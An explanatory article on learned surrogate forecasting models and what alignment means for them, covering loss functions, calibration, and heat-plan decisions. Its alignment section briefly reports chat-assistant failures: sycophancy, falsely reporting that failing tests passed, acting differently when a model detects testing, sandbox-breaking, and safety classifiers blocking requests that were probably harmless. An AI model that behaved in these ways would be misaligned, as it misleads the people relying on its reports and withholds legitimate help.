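# Aligning scientific surrogate models: weather, epidemic and economic forecasts that inform decisions

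## What a surrogate model is and how its output becomes a decision

A surrogate model is a fast learned model used in place of a slow computer simulation or direct knowledge of a system. Weather services, climate researchers, public health agencies and central banks build them. "Learned" means that a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its output fits a large set of examples. The trained model can then turn a description of today's atmosphere into a description of tomorrow's, or a set of assumptions about an epidemic into the curve that a long simulation would have produced.

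The main attraction of a surrogate model is that it needs less computing power. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has long run the Global Forecast System (GFS), which computes the weather from physical equations, and now also runs a learned counterpart, AIGFS. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, report that a 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing power of a GFS forecast and takes a quarter of the time. Some of that saving comes from AIGFS's coarser grid. When they compare sets of many forecasts at equal resolution, the learned system needs about 9% of the computing power, which is probably the fairer figure.

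### Simulators, emulators and data-driven forecasters

A *simulator* is a program that computes a system's behaviour from stated equations or rules. An *emulator* is a surrogate model that reproduces a simulator's behaviour, usually by training on the simulator's output. A *data-driven forecaster* is a surrogate model that learns from records of the real system.

| | Simulator | Emulator | Data-driven forecaster |
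|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | GFS, which solves equations for the movement and heating of air | A neural network that learns from archived GFS forecasts | A neural network that learns from decades of past weather |
| Climate | An Earth system model, run to 2100 under an emissions scenario | A network that learns from such runs and estimates the result for a scenario nobody has run | A network that learns from past weather and then runs forward for years |
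| Epidemics | A model that moves people between susceptible, infected and recovered groups at stated rates | A network that learns from thousands of those runs and helps to compare vaccination policies | A statistical model that learns from past weekly hospital admissions |
| Economics | A central bank's structural model of households, firms and interest rates | A network that learns from solutions of the structural model | A model that learns from payments data to estimate current growth |

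Usage in the field is looser than this. Wang and colleagues call AIGFS an "AI-based emulator" of GFS, but its developers started from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, and trained it further on reconstructions of the actual weather. AIGFS is therefore a data-driven forecaster that does the same job as GFS but was not trained to copy its forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines emulation as reproducing complex process-based models by simpler means, but *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) extends the word to models that learn only from observations or from reanalysis. A reanalysis is a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The usual one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

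The stricter usage is worth keeping because an emulator has two gaps between its output and the truth:

emulator − world = (emulator − simulator) + (simulator − world)

Suppose a climate simulator runs 1°C too cool on hot afternoons, and an emulator matches the simulator to within 0.1°C. The emulator will do very well in tests against new simulator runs, but a city that plans with it will still prepare for afternoons about 1°C cooler than the real ones. New simulator runs can only show how far the emulator is from the simulator, so measuring the simulator's own error requires observations of the real system. Schmidt and colleagues therefore expect a faithful emulator to reproduce the physical model's biases and to be difficult to validate in the same ways.

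A data-driven forecaster mostly avoids the second gap. But a simulator helped fill in ERA5 wherever observations were thin, so a weather model trained on ERA5 can pick up a little of the simulator's error. Data-driven climate models often have to learn from simulators. In *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), Doug McNeall, who leads the science of data-driven climate modelling at the UK Met Office, says that useful projections concern climates outside the observational record, so emulating existing physical models is a promising route.

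### Official use in late 2026

Weather services have gone furthest in adopting surrogate models. ECMWF, an intergovernmental body that supplies global forecasts to national services, made its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operational on 25 February 2025 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). This version, AIFS Single, produces one forecast at a time. On 1 July 2025 ECMWF (2025) added AIFS ENS, which produces 51, and ran it alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). On 12 May 2026 ECMWF (2026) upgraded the IFS and moved both learned systems to version 2. The new AIFS also predicts ocean waves and snow cover.

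In the United States, three systems started on 17 December 2025, according to the National Weather Service's *Changes to NCEP Models and Implementation Dates to NOAAPORT*: AIGFS; AIGEFS, its 31-member version; and HGEFS, a hybrid that pools those 31 forecasts with 31 from the physics-based equivalent. An improved AIGFS replaced the original version on 27 July 2026. Learned models also reach forecasters indirectly through the National Blend of Models, which combines many models into one set of guidance. Version 5.0 of the blend went live on 5 May 2026, and its new inputs include AIGFS and a second AI system, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0*.

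The National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's hurricane model in its official forecasts in 2025. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) compares storm-track forecasts for the 2025 Atlantic season and ranks DeepMind's model first and the centre's official forecast second. Simulators are still in use, and on 3 November 2026 NOAA introduced a new numerical model for North America, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, which updates hourly on a 3-kilometre grid.

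Epidemic forecasting works through hubs, where many teams submit forecasts in a common format and the organisers combine them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started FluSight, its influenza forecasting exercise, in the 2013–14 season, and a COVID-19 Forecast Hub followed in April 2020. The teams use simulators, statistical models and machine learning, so only some of the forecasts a hub combines come from surrogate models.

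Central banks use machine learning in more scattered ways. *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes Bank of Canada research that applies machine learning to payments data for *nowcasting*, or estimating the present state of the economy before official statistics appear. According to the paper, much of the bank's work with new data sources does not use AI intensively, beyond some machine learning in statistics, forecasting and text analysis. The European Central Bank has a machine-learning model of inflation.

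Climate emulators seem to inform decisions less than other surrogate models do. Schmidt and colleagues sorted the 60 papers that had cited ACE2, a prominent climate emulator, by 15 June 2026, and found two that used it in a practical application. Citations are a crude measure of use, since an agency can run a model without publishing a paper about it. Still, two out of 60 is low for a tool designed to need little computing power.

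### From observations to a warning

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Instruments don't measure most of the atmosphere at any given moment, so a weather service fills the gaps with a short forecast made a few hours earlier and corrects it with new measurements. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the centre's method, four-dimensional variational data assimilation, which combines such a forecast with data from satellites, weather stations and aircraft. The result, called the *analysis*, is the starting point for the next forecast. ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, starts from the analysis of the physics-based IFS, so it still depends on the IFS every time it runs. ECMWF is also testing AI-DOP, a system that forecasts directly from observations.

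AIFS Single takes two of these states, the current one and the one from six hours before, and computes the state six hours ahead. Each state holds temperature, wind, humidity and the height of pressure surfaces at several atmospheric levels (13 in version 1, with more in the stratosphere since version 2), and various surface variables, on a grid of about 0.25 degrees. The model then uses its own output to compute the next six hours. Forty of these steps make a ten-day forecast, which Moldovan and colleagues produce in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. Each step also computes some outputs, including rainfall, that the next step does not use.

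What the model does in each step depends on its training, and training needs a *loss function*, the number that training makes as small as possible. It defines what the model counts as an error. AIFS Single uses a weighted mean squared error,

L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

where fᵢ is a forecast value, yᵢ the value in the analysis, wᵢ a weight and N the number of values. The developers choose the weights. One factor in them is max(pressure/1000, 0.2), with pressure in hectopascals, so that an error at 850 hPa, around 1.5 km up, counts 0.85, while the same error high in the stratosphere counts 0.2. The choice of formula is open as well. When the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) took effect, the mean squared error at grid points gave way to a loss that compares wave-like patterns over the whole sphere.

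Version 1 of AIFS Single was trained in two phases. It first learned to predict single six-hour steps, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. It then learned to continue from its own predictions by forecasting up to 12 steps in a row, using ECMWF's own analyses from 2016 to 2022.

A single run gives a single future, with no indication of how likely it is. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread expresses the uncertainty. AIFS ENS has 50 perturbed members and one control member, and the perturbed members differ for two reasons. One is the starting point. As *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) explains, AIFS ENS borrows its initial states from the IFS ensemble, which builds them roughly as

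xᵢ = xₐ + (eᵢ − ē) + sᵢ

Here xₐ is the best single analysis. The term in brackets is the difference between one of several parallel analyses and their average, so it represents uncertainty about the present state. The last term, sᵢ, adds a random mixture of *singular vectors*, which are disturbances that grow especially fast.

The other reason members differ is noise inside the network. Each new random seed yields another member, as Lang and Magnusson describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the model learns during training to shape the noise to match the uncertainty in the coming weather. The training loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the value that occurred. NOAA's AIGEFS also uses perturbed starting points from its physics-based counterpart, but the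 rest of the variation among its members comes from using several versions of the network, saved at different points in training.

The raw probability of an event is the fraction of ensemble members that forecast it. If 10 of 51 members forecast that a city will exceed its danger threshold on Thursday, the raw probability is 10/51, or about 0.2.

The model's output goes through a forecaster before it reaches the public. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), Michael Brennan, the director of the National Hurricane Center, says his staff blend the best learned and physical models because every storm poses different problems. The centre issues updates every six hours during an active hurricane, and a model's forecast can shift sharply from one update to the next. Forecasters provide continuity between updates and translate the storm forecast into a forecast of the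 hazards people will face. They then issue a warning, and somebody has to decide how to respond. That decision may depend partly on how much people trust a forecast made with AI.

### The heat plan

For example, a city might have a heat plan that opens cooling centres and sends staff to check on elderly residents who live alone. Activating the plan costs 1 unit. If dangerous heat arrives and the city has not activated the plan, it suffers a loss of 10 units that the plan would have prevented.

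Let p be the probability of dangerous heat. The city pays 1 with the plan, whatever happens, and has an expected loss of 10p without it. The plan therefore has the lower expected cost when 10p > 1, or p > 0.1. More generally, protective action lowers the expected cost when the probability of the harmful event exceeds the *cost-loss ratio*, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents.

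In a 51-member ensemble, five hot members give a probability of 0.098 and six give 0.118. The decision therefore depends on the sixth hottest member. The ensemble average, which a newspaper might print as "the forecast", has little effect on it. The city should also expect to activate the plan on many days when no dangerous heat comes. At a probability of 0.15, activation is the right choice even though it will look unnecessary afterwards 17 times out of 20.

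Under this rule, a forecast error does harm only if it changes the decision. If the true probability is 0.3 and the model gives 0.6, the city activates the plan either way and loses nothing. If the true probability is 0.15 and the model gives 0.05, the error is smaller, but it leads the city to stay idle and take on an expected loss of 1.5 to save a cost of 1.

Real plans are more complicated than this. A plan that prevents only half of the loss has a threshold of 0.2, and expressing deaths and overtime pay in the same unit requires a political judgement that cannot be derived from a forecast.

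### Calibration and distribution shift

The rule works only if the forecast has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, dangerous heat should occur on about a fifth of the days for which the forecast gives it a 20% chance. For ensembles, Lang and Magnusson use a related check of whether the spread of the members, measured as a standard deviation, matches the typical error of their average.

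A useful forecast has to separate the dangerous days from the others as well as get the frequencies right. If dangerous heat comes on 5% of summer days, a forecaster who says "5%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the city never activates its plan and loses an average of 0.5 units a day. With perfect foresight, it would activate the plan only on the dangerous days and lose an average of 0.05 units a day.

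A model can also lose its calibration when conditions change. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which people use the model. The distribution of the inputs, P(x), can change while P(y | x), the chance of each outcome y given the inputs x, stays the same. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, so that P(y | x) differs even for familiar inputs.

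Suppose the city also predicts heat-related hospital admissions from temperature. If it has a run of 41°C days when its records stop at 38°C, the inputs have changed. People's bodies respond to heat as they did before, and the old records are still correct, but they don't cover 41°C. A model can still predict admissions accurately if it has learned the right relation between temperature and admissions. If instead half the city installs air conditioning, that relation changes. A 36°C day now sends fewer people to hospital, so predictions based on the old records are wrong even at the temperatures with the most data. No model can adjust for this unless its inputs include whatever changed, here the air conditioning. The city can spot unusual inputs on the day, but it can detect a changed relation only once admissions data come in.

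Weather services routinely deal with shift. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) gives matching the current climate as one reason for training on recent years in the last phase. Before the May 2026 upgrade of the IFS, which would alter the analysis that AIFS starts from, Clare, Hahner and colleagues trained the new AIFS on several months of experimental data from the upgraded system (*Implementation of AIFS v2*). They could do this because ECMWF runs both systems and knew the date in advance, whereas a health agency gets no such notice of a new virus variant. Even this upgrade changes more than the inputs. If the new analysis describes the same air with slightly different numbers, the relation between those numbers and tomorrow's weather also changes slightly.

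## What alignment means for a forecasting model and for a chat assistant

In AI research, *alignment* usually means getting a system to do what people want. Most of the practical work concerns chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, which are language models trained to follow instructions and converse. A forecasting model does neither, so the term may not apply to it.

### How developers align a chat assistant

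A language model starts out as a predictor of text, and developers turn it into an assistant in stages. *A-IPO* (2025), a paper on preference training, describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then generate pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a person (or, often, another AI) marks the better one. From many such pairs they fit a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), so that

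P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the assistant in its current state, π_ref is the version from before this stage, and KL measures how much their answers differ. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift from the earlier version. Without this penalty, the assistant could produce strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

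Companies also write principles for their assistants. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) quotes a line from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, under which the model should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Developers also train assistants to decline some requests, and separate classifiers can block others. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and another Claude model answers instead. In early testing, they blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version's classifiers did. If the safeguards are just as robust, as Anthropic says, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

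One typical failure of chat assistants is *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. Preference training can produce it because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. Another is *deception*, such as reporting that a program passed its tests when it failed them. A third is *harmful compliance*, or helping with something the assistant should have refused, such as writing malware. Each of these failures requires a person for the assistant to please, mislead or help.

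### Where a forecasting model differs

A chat assistant gets much of its objective from people's opinions of its answers. The objective of AIFS Single comes from a squared-error formula and an archive of past weather. Its developers use their judgement when they choose the weights, the data and the design of the network, but once training ends nobody can tell the model what a particular forecast is for. An assistant's operator can still give it instructions in the system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A city can't tell AIFS that a missed heatwave is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary alert, so it can only apply its own threshold to the output.

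A rater can compare two of a chat assistant's answers in minutes but may not know which is true. Forecasters can check a forecast against the outcome, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They wait days to check a temperature forecast, weeks for hospital admissions, and decades for a climate projection, long after the decisions it informed. The outcome shows only how accurate the forecast was, not whether acting on it helped. If a city activates its heat plan and few people die, the records don't show how many would have died without the plan.

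Errors in a forecast are hard to see. A reader can sometimes spot flattery or a dangerous recipe in a chat answer, but "33°C on Thursday" looks the same whether it is right or five degrees too low. A probability is even harder to check, because one Thursday's weather, hot or mild, cannot show that a 20% chance of heat was wrong. Forecasts of several variables can also look fine individually when the relationship between them is wrong. *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science* (Kelp, Arzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Microsoft's Aurora model that other researchers had fine-tuned for air chemistry. It forecasts individual pollutants skilfully up to five days ahead, but it does not preserve the chemical relationship between nitrogen oxides and ozone, and in some places it predicts negative concentrations.

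Kelp and colleagues also point out that a language model can write out intermediate reasoning, while an Earth science model produces nothing similar to read. The difference is real but perhaps smaller than it seems, because an assistant's written reasoning can leave out what actually produced the answer.

Failures of the two systems also harm different people. A sycophantic answer mostly hurts the person who asked, who can argue with it or try another assistant. An assistant that writes malware is an exception, since the malware hurts people outside the conversation. A weather model's output goes to a forecaster and then to an official, and a missed heatwave hurts people, such as elderly residents, who never saw that output.

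Chat assistants' ability to recognise tests is a growing problem. cheema cites Anthropic's November 2026 finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal readouts from Claude Mythos 5.2 linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A weather model's inputs are grids of temperature, wind and pressure, which don't show whether anyone will act on the forecast. Researchers can therefore test it on thirty past summers without worrying that it will behave well only during the test.

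Tests on past summers can still mislead, for more ordinary reasons. The test may use reanalysis data while the live system starts from a slightly different operational analysis. The developers also know which test is coming, even though the model has no information about it. Kelp and colleagues complain that leaderboards favour models optimised for a score over models with a valid internal representation of the physical system.

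### Alignment as a gap between purpose and training

There are three main positions on whether a forecasting model can be misaligned. The broadest is that a wrong objective, distribution shift and weak oversight are alignment problems in any learned system. The idea goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though the term they use is *accidents*, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They sort accidents by where the process went wrong:

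- The designer chose an objective that leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.
- The designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it, but checking it is too expensive to do often.
- The objective is right, but the training data or the model is inadequate, so the system makes bad decisions.

Amodei and colleagues say their analysis covers supervised learning as well as agents, and the heat plan has an example of each of the three problems they describe. The objective is wrong if the loss averages errors over the whole globe, because it then weights an error over the mid-Pacific about as heavily as one over the city. More data would not change that. The city wants to know how many deaths a better forecast would prevent, but nobody can measure that every week. The data may also be inadequate, for example if the records stop at 38°C and the city reaches 41°C.

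When inputs differ from the training data, Amodei and colleagues worry most about silent failure. They want a system to perform well on such inputs and to detect when it is performing badly. An ensemble whose forecasts cluster tightly around the wrong temperature during record heat would fail at both. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that learned weather models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes absent from their training data.

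"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses some problems that don't apply to weather models. Two of these are side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, and dangerous exploration, such as the robot trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet. A weather model takes no actions while it learns, so it has no counterpart to either. The paper also says that systems that only output a recommendation usually have relatively limited potential for harm, unlike systems that can cause harm people cannot necessarily correct. This seems about right for hurricane forecasts, because the National Hurricane Center's staff compare several models and can discount one that looks wrong. It is less reassuring for a city official who receives a probability of 0.05 and has no way to find out that it should be 0.15.

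*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as a mismatch between what the user really wants and the *proxy* that a model trains on, meaning a particular loss function together with a particular distribution of data. Its example is a classifier. The user cares about how often the classifier is wrong, but the developer trains it on the hinge loss, which is easier to compute with. The definition doesn't require a system to have language or intentions, so it also covers a weather model.

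The same paper's remedy is to use several proxies, each with its own loss, data and maximum acceptable loss. For the heat plan, one might be squared error over the globe in recent years, and another might score the model's probability of dangerous heat in large cities on every summer day. A model would have to pass both. These resemble the checks a careful weather service already runs, so "alignment" may be just a new label for them.

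### Alignment as trying to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later proposed a much narrower meaning of alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned. The definition concerns motives, so better knowledge or ability would make A more useful but not more aligned.

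The distinction between motive and ability is useful for an assistant. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 outperforms its predecessor on various agentic tasks, but that its alignment risk, though very low, is higher than that of previous Sonnet models. A weather model seems to have only ability. If it misses a heatwave, it lacked the data, the resolution or the right training. Christiano writes that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. He notes that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but that it is wrong to say humans have an incentive to maximise it. So it would not help to claim that AIFS "wants" to minimise squared error.

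On this view, the work should be called *model validation*, which means checking that a model is good enough for its intended use. Banks and weather services have done this for decades, and US guidance for banks covers forecasting models but not generative AI. I think this view is right about motives in today's forecasting models, though I leave aside whether training a model on outcomes that its forecasts influence could give it an incentive to steer them.

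 It also has a practical consequence, which is that testing AIFS for deception or harmful compliance would be a waste of time.

The claim that only the name is new is weaker. Kelp and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a learned model the way modellers validate a simulator. Developers can trace a simulator's error to a physical assumption in its equations. A learned model can get low errors from associations that have little to do with the physics. For example, it might predict surface ozone mostly from temperature, then fail when wildfire smoke or a change in emissions breaks the usual correlation. Simulators have tuned parameters too, but a learned model depends far more on its loss function and data, so developers need to check more carefully than before that these suit the model's purpose. Kelp and colleagues call the problem an AI safety concern and propose a research programme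 on it, without attributing motives to any model.

Much of the disagreement is about priorities. Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible. He prefers the narrow one because the broad one includes problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need different techniques. That is a reasonable way to divide research on powerful AI, but a city choosing a heat forecast has other priorities.

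### Recent uses of the word for scientific models

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 apply the word "alignment" to scientific models. The clearest case is Sun, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Align-DA*, who use preference training for data assimilation, the step that estimates the current state of the atmosphere. Their network generates candidate analyses from an earlier short forecast. Three rewards then rank the candidates: accuracy, the skill of a forecast that starts from the candidate, and agreement with physical relationships such as the approximate balance between pressure forces and the effect of the Earth's rotation. Given a winner w and a loser l, training minimises

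L = −log σ(β[log(p(w)/p_ref(w)) − log(p(l)/p_ref(l))])

where p is the probability that the network assigns to a candidate and p_ref is the probability from before this stage. The loss falls as the network shifts probability from the loser to the winner. This is *direct preference optimisation*, which developers also use on chat assistants because it needs no separate reward model. Sun and colleagues report consistent improvements in the analyses, and they can adapt the analyses to different tasks by changing the mix of rewards. So at least one alignment technique works on a weather system. Measurements take the place of human raters, however, and none of the three rewards refers to a decision that anyone makes with the forecast.

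*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that aligning a model to humans biases it away from the rest of nature, so there may be good reason to oppose alignment altogether when the goal is scientific inference. For example, if a weather service trained a model on its forecasters' choices of the more realistic of two maps, forecasters who had never seen 45°C in their region might reject the correct map. The model would then learn a form of sycophancy, matching the forecasters' expectations instead of the weather. This is a good objection to letting people's expectations shape the forecast. It is a much weaker objection to letting people decide which errors matter most, which a developer has to do anyway when weighting a loss function.

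### Aligning the institution as well

The remaining position is that the model should be aligned together with the institution that uses it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue for aligning AI systems in general together with institutions. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise locates the problem in the social and technical structure around a system.

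Suppose two cities receive the same well-calibrated forecast of a 15% chance of dangerous heat. One activates its heat plan. The other looks only at the ensemble average, which shows a warm but safe day, and does nothing. Retraining the model would not help the second city.

Institutions also act on the same forecast at different probabilities. A power company might act only when the probability reaches 40%, while the city acts at 10%. A calibrated probability can serve both, since each applies its own threshold. This gives a forecasting model an advantage over a chat assistant, which often has to give one answer to a question on which its users' values conflict. The advantage is limited, because developers still choose which regions and variables get the most weight in training, and those choices can favour some users over others.

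The institutional view can be too broad. If a city never funded its cooling centres, people will die in a heatwave even if the forecast is good and officials read it sensibly. Calling the forecasting system misaligned in that case would make the term useless for finding faults. A narrower version covers only how much people rely on the model's output and whether its record justifies that much reliance. Researchers can test this, for instance by checking whether forecasters improve a forecast when they override the model.

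### A working definition

A usable definition can leave out motives and keep the parts that someone can check. A forecasting model is aligned with a particular use to the extent that:

1. **The loss matches the decision.** Forecasts that do better on the loss also lead to better decisions in that use.
2. **The match holds in the conditions of use.** It survives the weather, behaviour and policies that the model will actually meet, including those missing from its training data.
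3. **Reliance matches reliability.** People lean on the forecast where it has earned it and look elsewhere where it hasn't.

*Misaligned by Design* (2025), which applies the language of alignment to predictive classifiers, warns that building the harm from each kind of error into the training loss can backfire. Training has to teach a model how its inputs relate to outcomes, and also how to turn that into outputs that suit the user's needs. A loss that fits those needs in theory can be a poor one for learning how inputs relate to outcomes. Matching the loss to the decision therefore does not mean writing the user's harms into the training loss.

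There is a simpler problem as well. For the city, a missed hot day costs 9 units more than activating the plan would have, and a false alarm costs 1 unit more than staying idle. Suppose a developer therefore trains a model on log loss, a standard score for probabilities, and gives hot days nine times the weight. When the true probability is p, the output that minimises the expected loss is

q = 9p / (1 + 8p)

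At p = 0.1, the city's threshold, q is 0.5. The city can still make the right decisions if its staff know to act at 0.5. If they mistake q for a probability and act at 0.1 as usual, they will activate the plan whenever the true chance exceeds about 1.2%. The power company would also have to undo the weighting before using the forecast. It is usually safer to train for accurate probabilities and let each user apply its own costs afterwards.

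Under this definition, a model is aligned with a particular use, so the same model can be well aligned with one job and badly aligned with another. A model that forecasts high-altitude winds accurately may serve airlines well and still understate extreme heat at street level. Each condition can also fail while the others hold, and who has to fix the problem depends on which one failed. Developers can change a loss function, but if a city's staff ignore a reliable forecast, the city has to change how they work.

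## How the training loss shapes the forecast

A single-number forecast reduces a range of possible outcomes to one value, and the loss function determines which value. Suppose the city with the heat plan faces a 20% chance of 44°C on Thursday and an 80% chance of 36°C. The city treats anything above 40°C as dangerous. As before, activating the plan costs 1, and a dangerous day without the plan costs 10.

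### Means, medians and quantiles

For a forecast of x degrees, the expected squared error is 0.2(44 − x)² + 0.8(36 − x)², which is smallest at the mean outcome, x = 37.6. The mean minimises expected squared error for any distribution, because the slope is 2(x − E[Y]), where Y is the outcome, and this is zero only at x = E[Y]. A model that had learned to minimise squared error would therefore forecast 37.6°C, a temperature that cannot occur in this example. Since 37.6 is below the trigger of 40, a city that compares the two would not act, and its expected loss would be 2, when acting would have cost 1.

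Minimizing absolute error instead gives the median, here 36°C, and the city again takes no action. Raising x slightly increases the error if the outcome is below x and reduces it if the outcome is above, and the two effects balance when half the probability lies on each side.

An asymmetric loss can produce a more useful number. If the loss is 0.9 for each degree of underforecasting and 0.1 for each degree of overforecasting, the best forecast is the 90th percentile, which is 44°C. The city wants to act when the chance of exceeding 40°C is above 10%, which is the same as acting when the 90th percentile is above 40°C. The power company, which acts only when that chance reaches 40%, would need the 60th percentile, which is 36°C.

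*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a scoring function that doesn't match the quantity being forecast can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" knows the process and forecasts the true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has by far the lowest squared error. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 versus 0.97, because absolute error favors forecasts of the median, which is less than half the mean here. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should name the scoring function or the desired quantity in advance. The developers of a weather model make that choice for all its users when they pick a training loss.

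### The double penalty

Squared error causes more trouble with storms, which can be in the wrong place as well as at the wrong strength. For example, a storm with winds 20 m/s above normal might be about to hit one of four towns, each equally likely. A forecast that puts the full storm in one town is right a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 20 m/s in both the town it named and the town the storm hit, so its squared error is 20² + 20² = 800. Meteorologists call this double counting of a misplaced storm the *double penalty*.

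The expected squared error of that forecast is 600. Forecasting no storm gives 400, and forecasting winds 5 m/s above normal in all four towns gives 300. The best forecast by this measure is a stiff breeze across the region, even though it is certain that exactly one town will have a storm.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the general result. If the weather varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast has standard deviation s and correlation r with the weather, the expected squared error is

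s² + 1 − 2sr

which is smallest when s = r. If the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast varies only half as much as the real weather.

The same calculation applies separately to patterns of each size. Broad pressure patterns stay predictable for days but small features do not, so training mostly removes the small ones from the forecast, and removes more of them at longer range. Subich and colleagues measured this *blurring* in GraphCast, whose grid spacing is about 28 km. Its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the natural variance at wavelengths of 1,250 km, which is much larger than most of a hurricane's structure.

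### Extreme heat two weeks ahead

Blurring matters to the heat plan because it removes hot extremes, among other things. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six learned models and three physics-based ones forecast six major heat events between 2021 and 2024, 10 to 15 days ahead. The paper defined extreme heat as a temperature at least two standard deviations above the 1990–2019 average for that place, date and time of day.

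Their measure of blurring, the *spectral score*, compares how much temperature varies at each wavelength in the forecast and in reality. A perfect match scores 1. A score of 0.81 means that the forecast and real variation differ by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 0.09 means a factor of about 8. *Recall* is the share of the area with extreme heat that the model forecast as extreme. The table gives results for day 10 and then day 15. The spectral score covers land and oceans, and the other results cover all land only.

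| Model | Typical error (RMSE, °C) | Spectral score | Extreme-heat area, forecast ÷ actual | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuXi (learned) | 3.09 → 3.45 | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.24 | 13% → 4% |
| ArchesWeather (learned) | 3.09 → 3.58 | 0.44 → 0.32 | 0.26 → 0.05 | 9% → 1% |
| GraphCast (learned) | 3.64 → 4.54 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.15 | 7% → 3% |
| AIFS (learned) | 3.48 → 4.32 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.64 → 0.66 | 18% → 11% |
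| ECMWF's IFS (physics) | 3.83 → 4.55 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 23% → 14% |
| US model (physics) | 4.15 → 4.77 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 1.39 → 1.39 | 37% → 27% |

FuXi and ArchesWeather have the lowest errors but predict almost none of the extreme heat by day 15. Forecasting the average for the date gives an error of 3.56°C and a recall of zero, and these two models drift towards that forecast as the range increases. FuXi uses a separate network for days 10 to 15, and its spectral score falls from 0.34 on day 10 to 0.23 on day 11, when the new network takes over. FuXi is trained on absolute error and the other five learned models on squared error, so training a model to predict the median instead of the mean does not eliminate blurring.

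But the loss doesn't explain everything in the table. The version of ArchesWeather in the test averages the output of four networks, which smooths the forecast further. GraphCast has a respectable spectral score but forecasts less than a quarter of the extreme-heat area. By day 15 it also forecasts 62% too much extreme cold, which looks more like a cold bias than like blurring.

A model can raise its recall by forecasting heat everywhere. The US model has the highest recall partly because it forecasts 39% too much extreme heat. Decancq and colleagues also calculate a score that discounts hits expected by chance. On that score, IFS leads AIFS only slightly, by 11.7 to 10.5 on day 10 and by 6.0 to 5.7 on day 15. During the heat events, AIFS has a lower typical error than IFS, 3.5°C against 4.4°C on day 10. A city choosing between the two would pick AIFS if it judged them by typical error and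 IFS if it judged them by recall.

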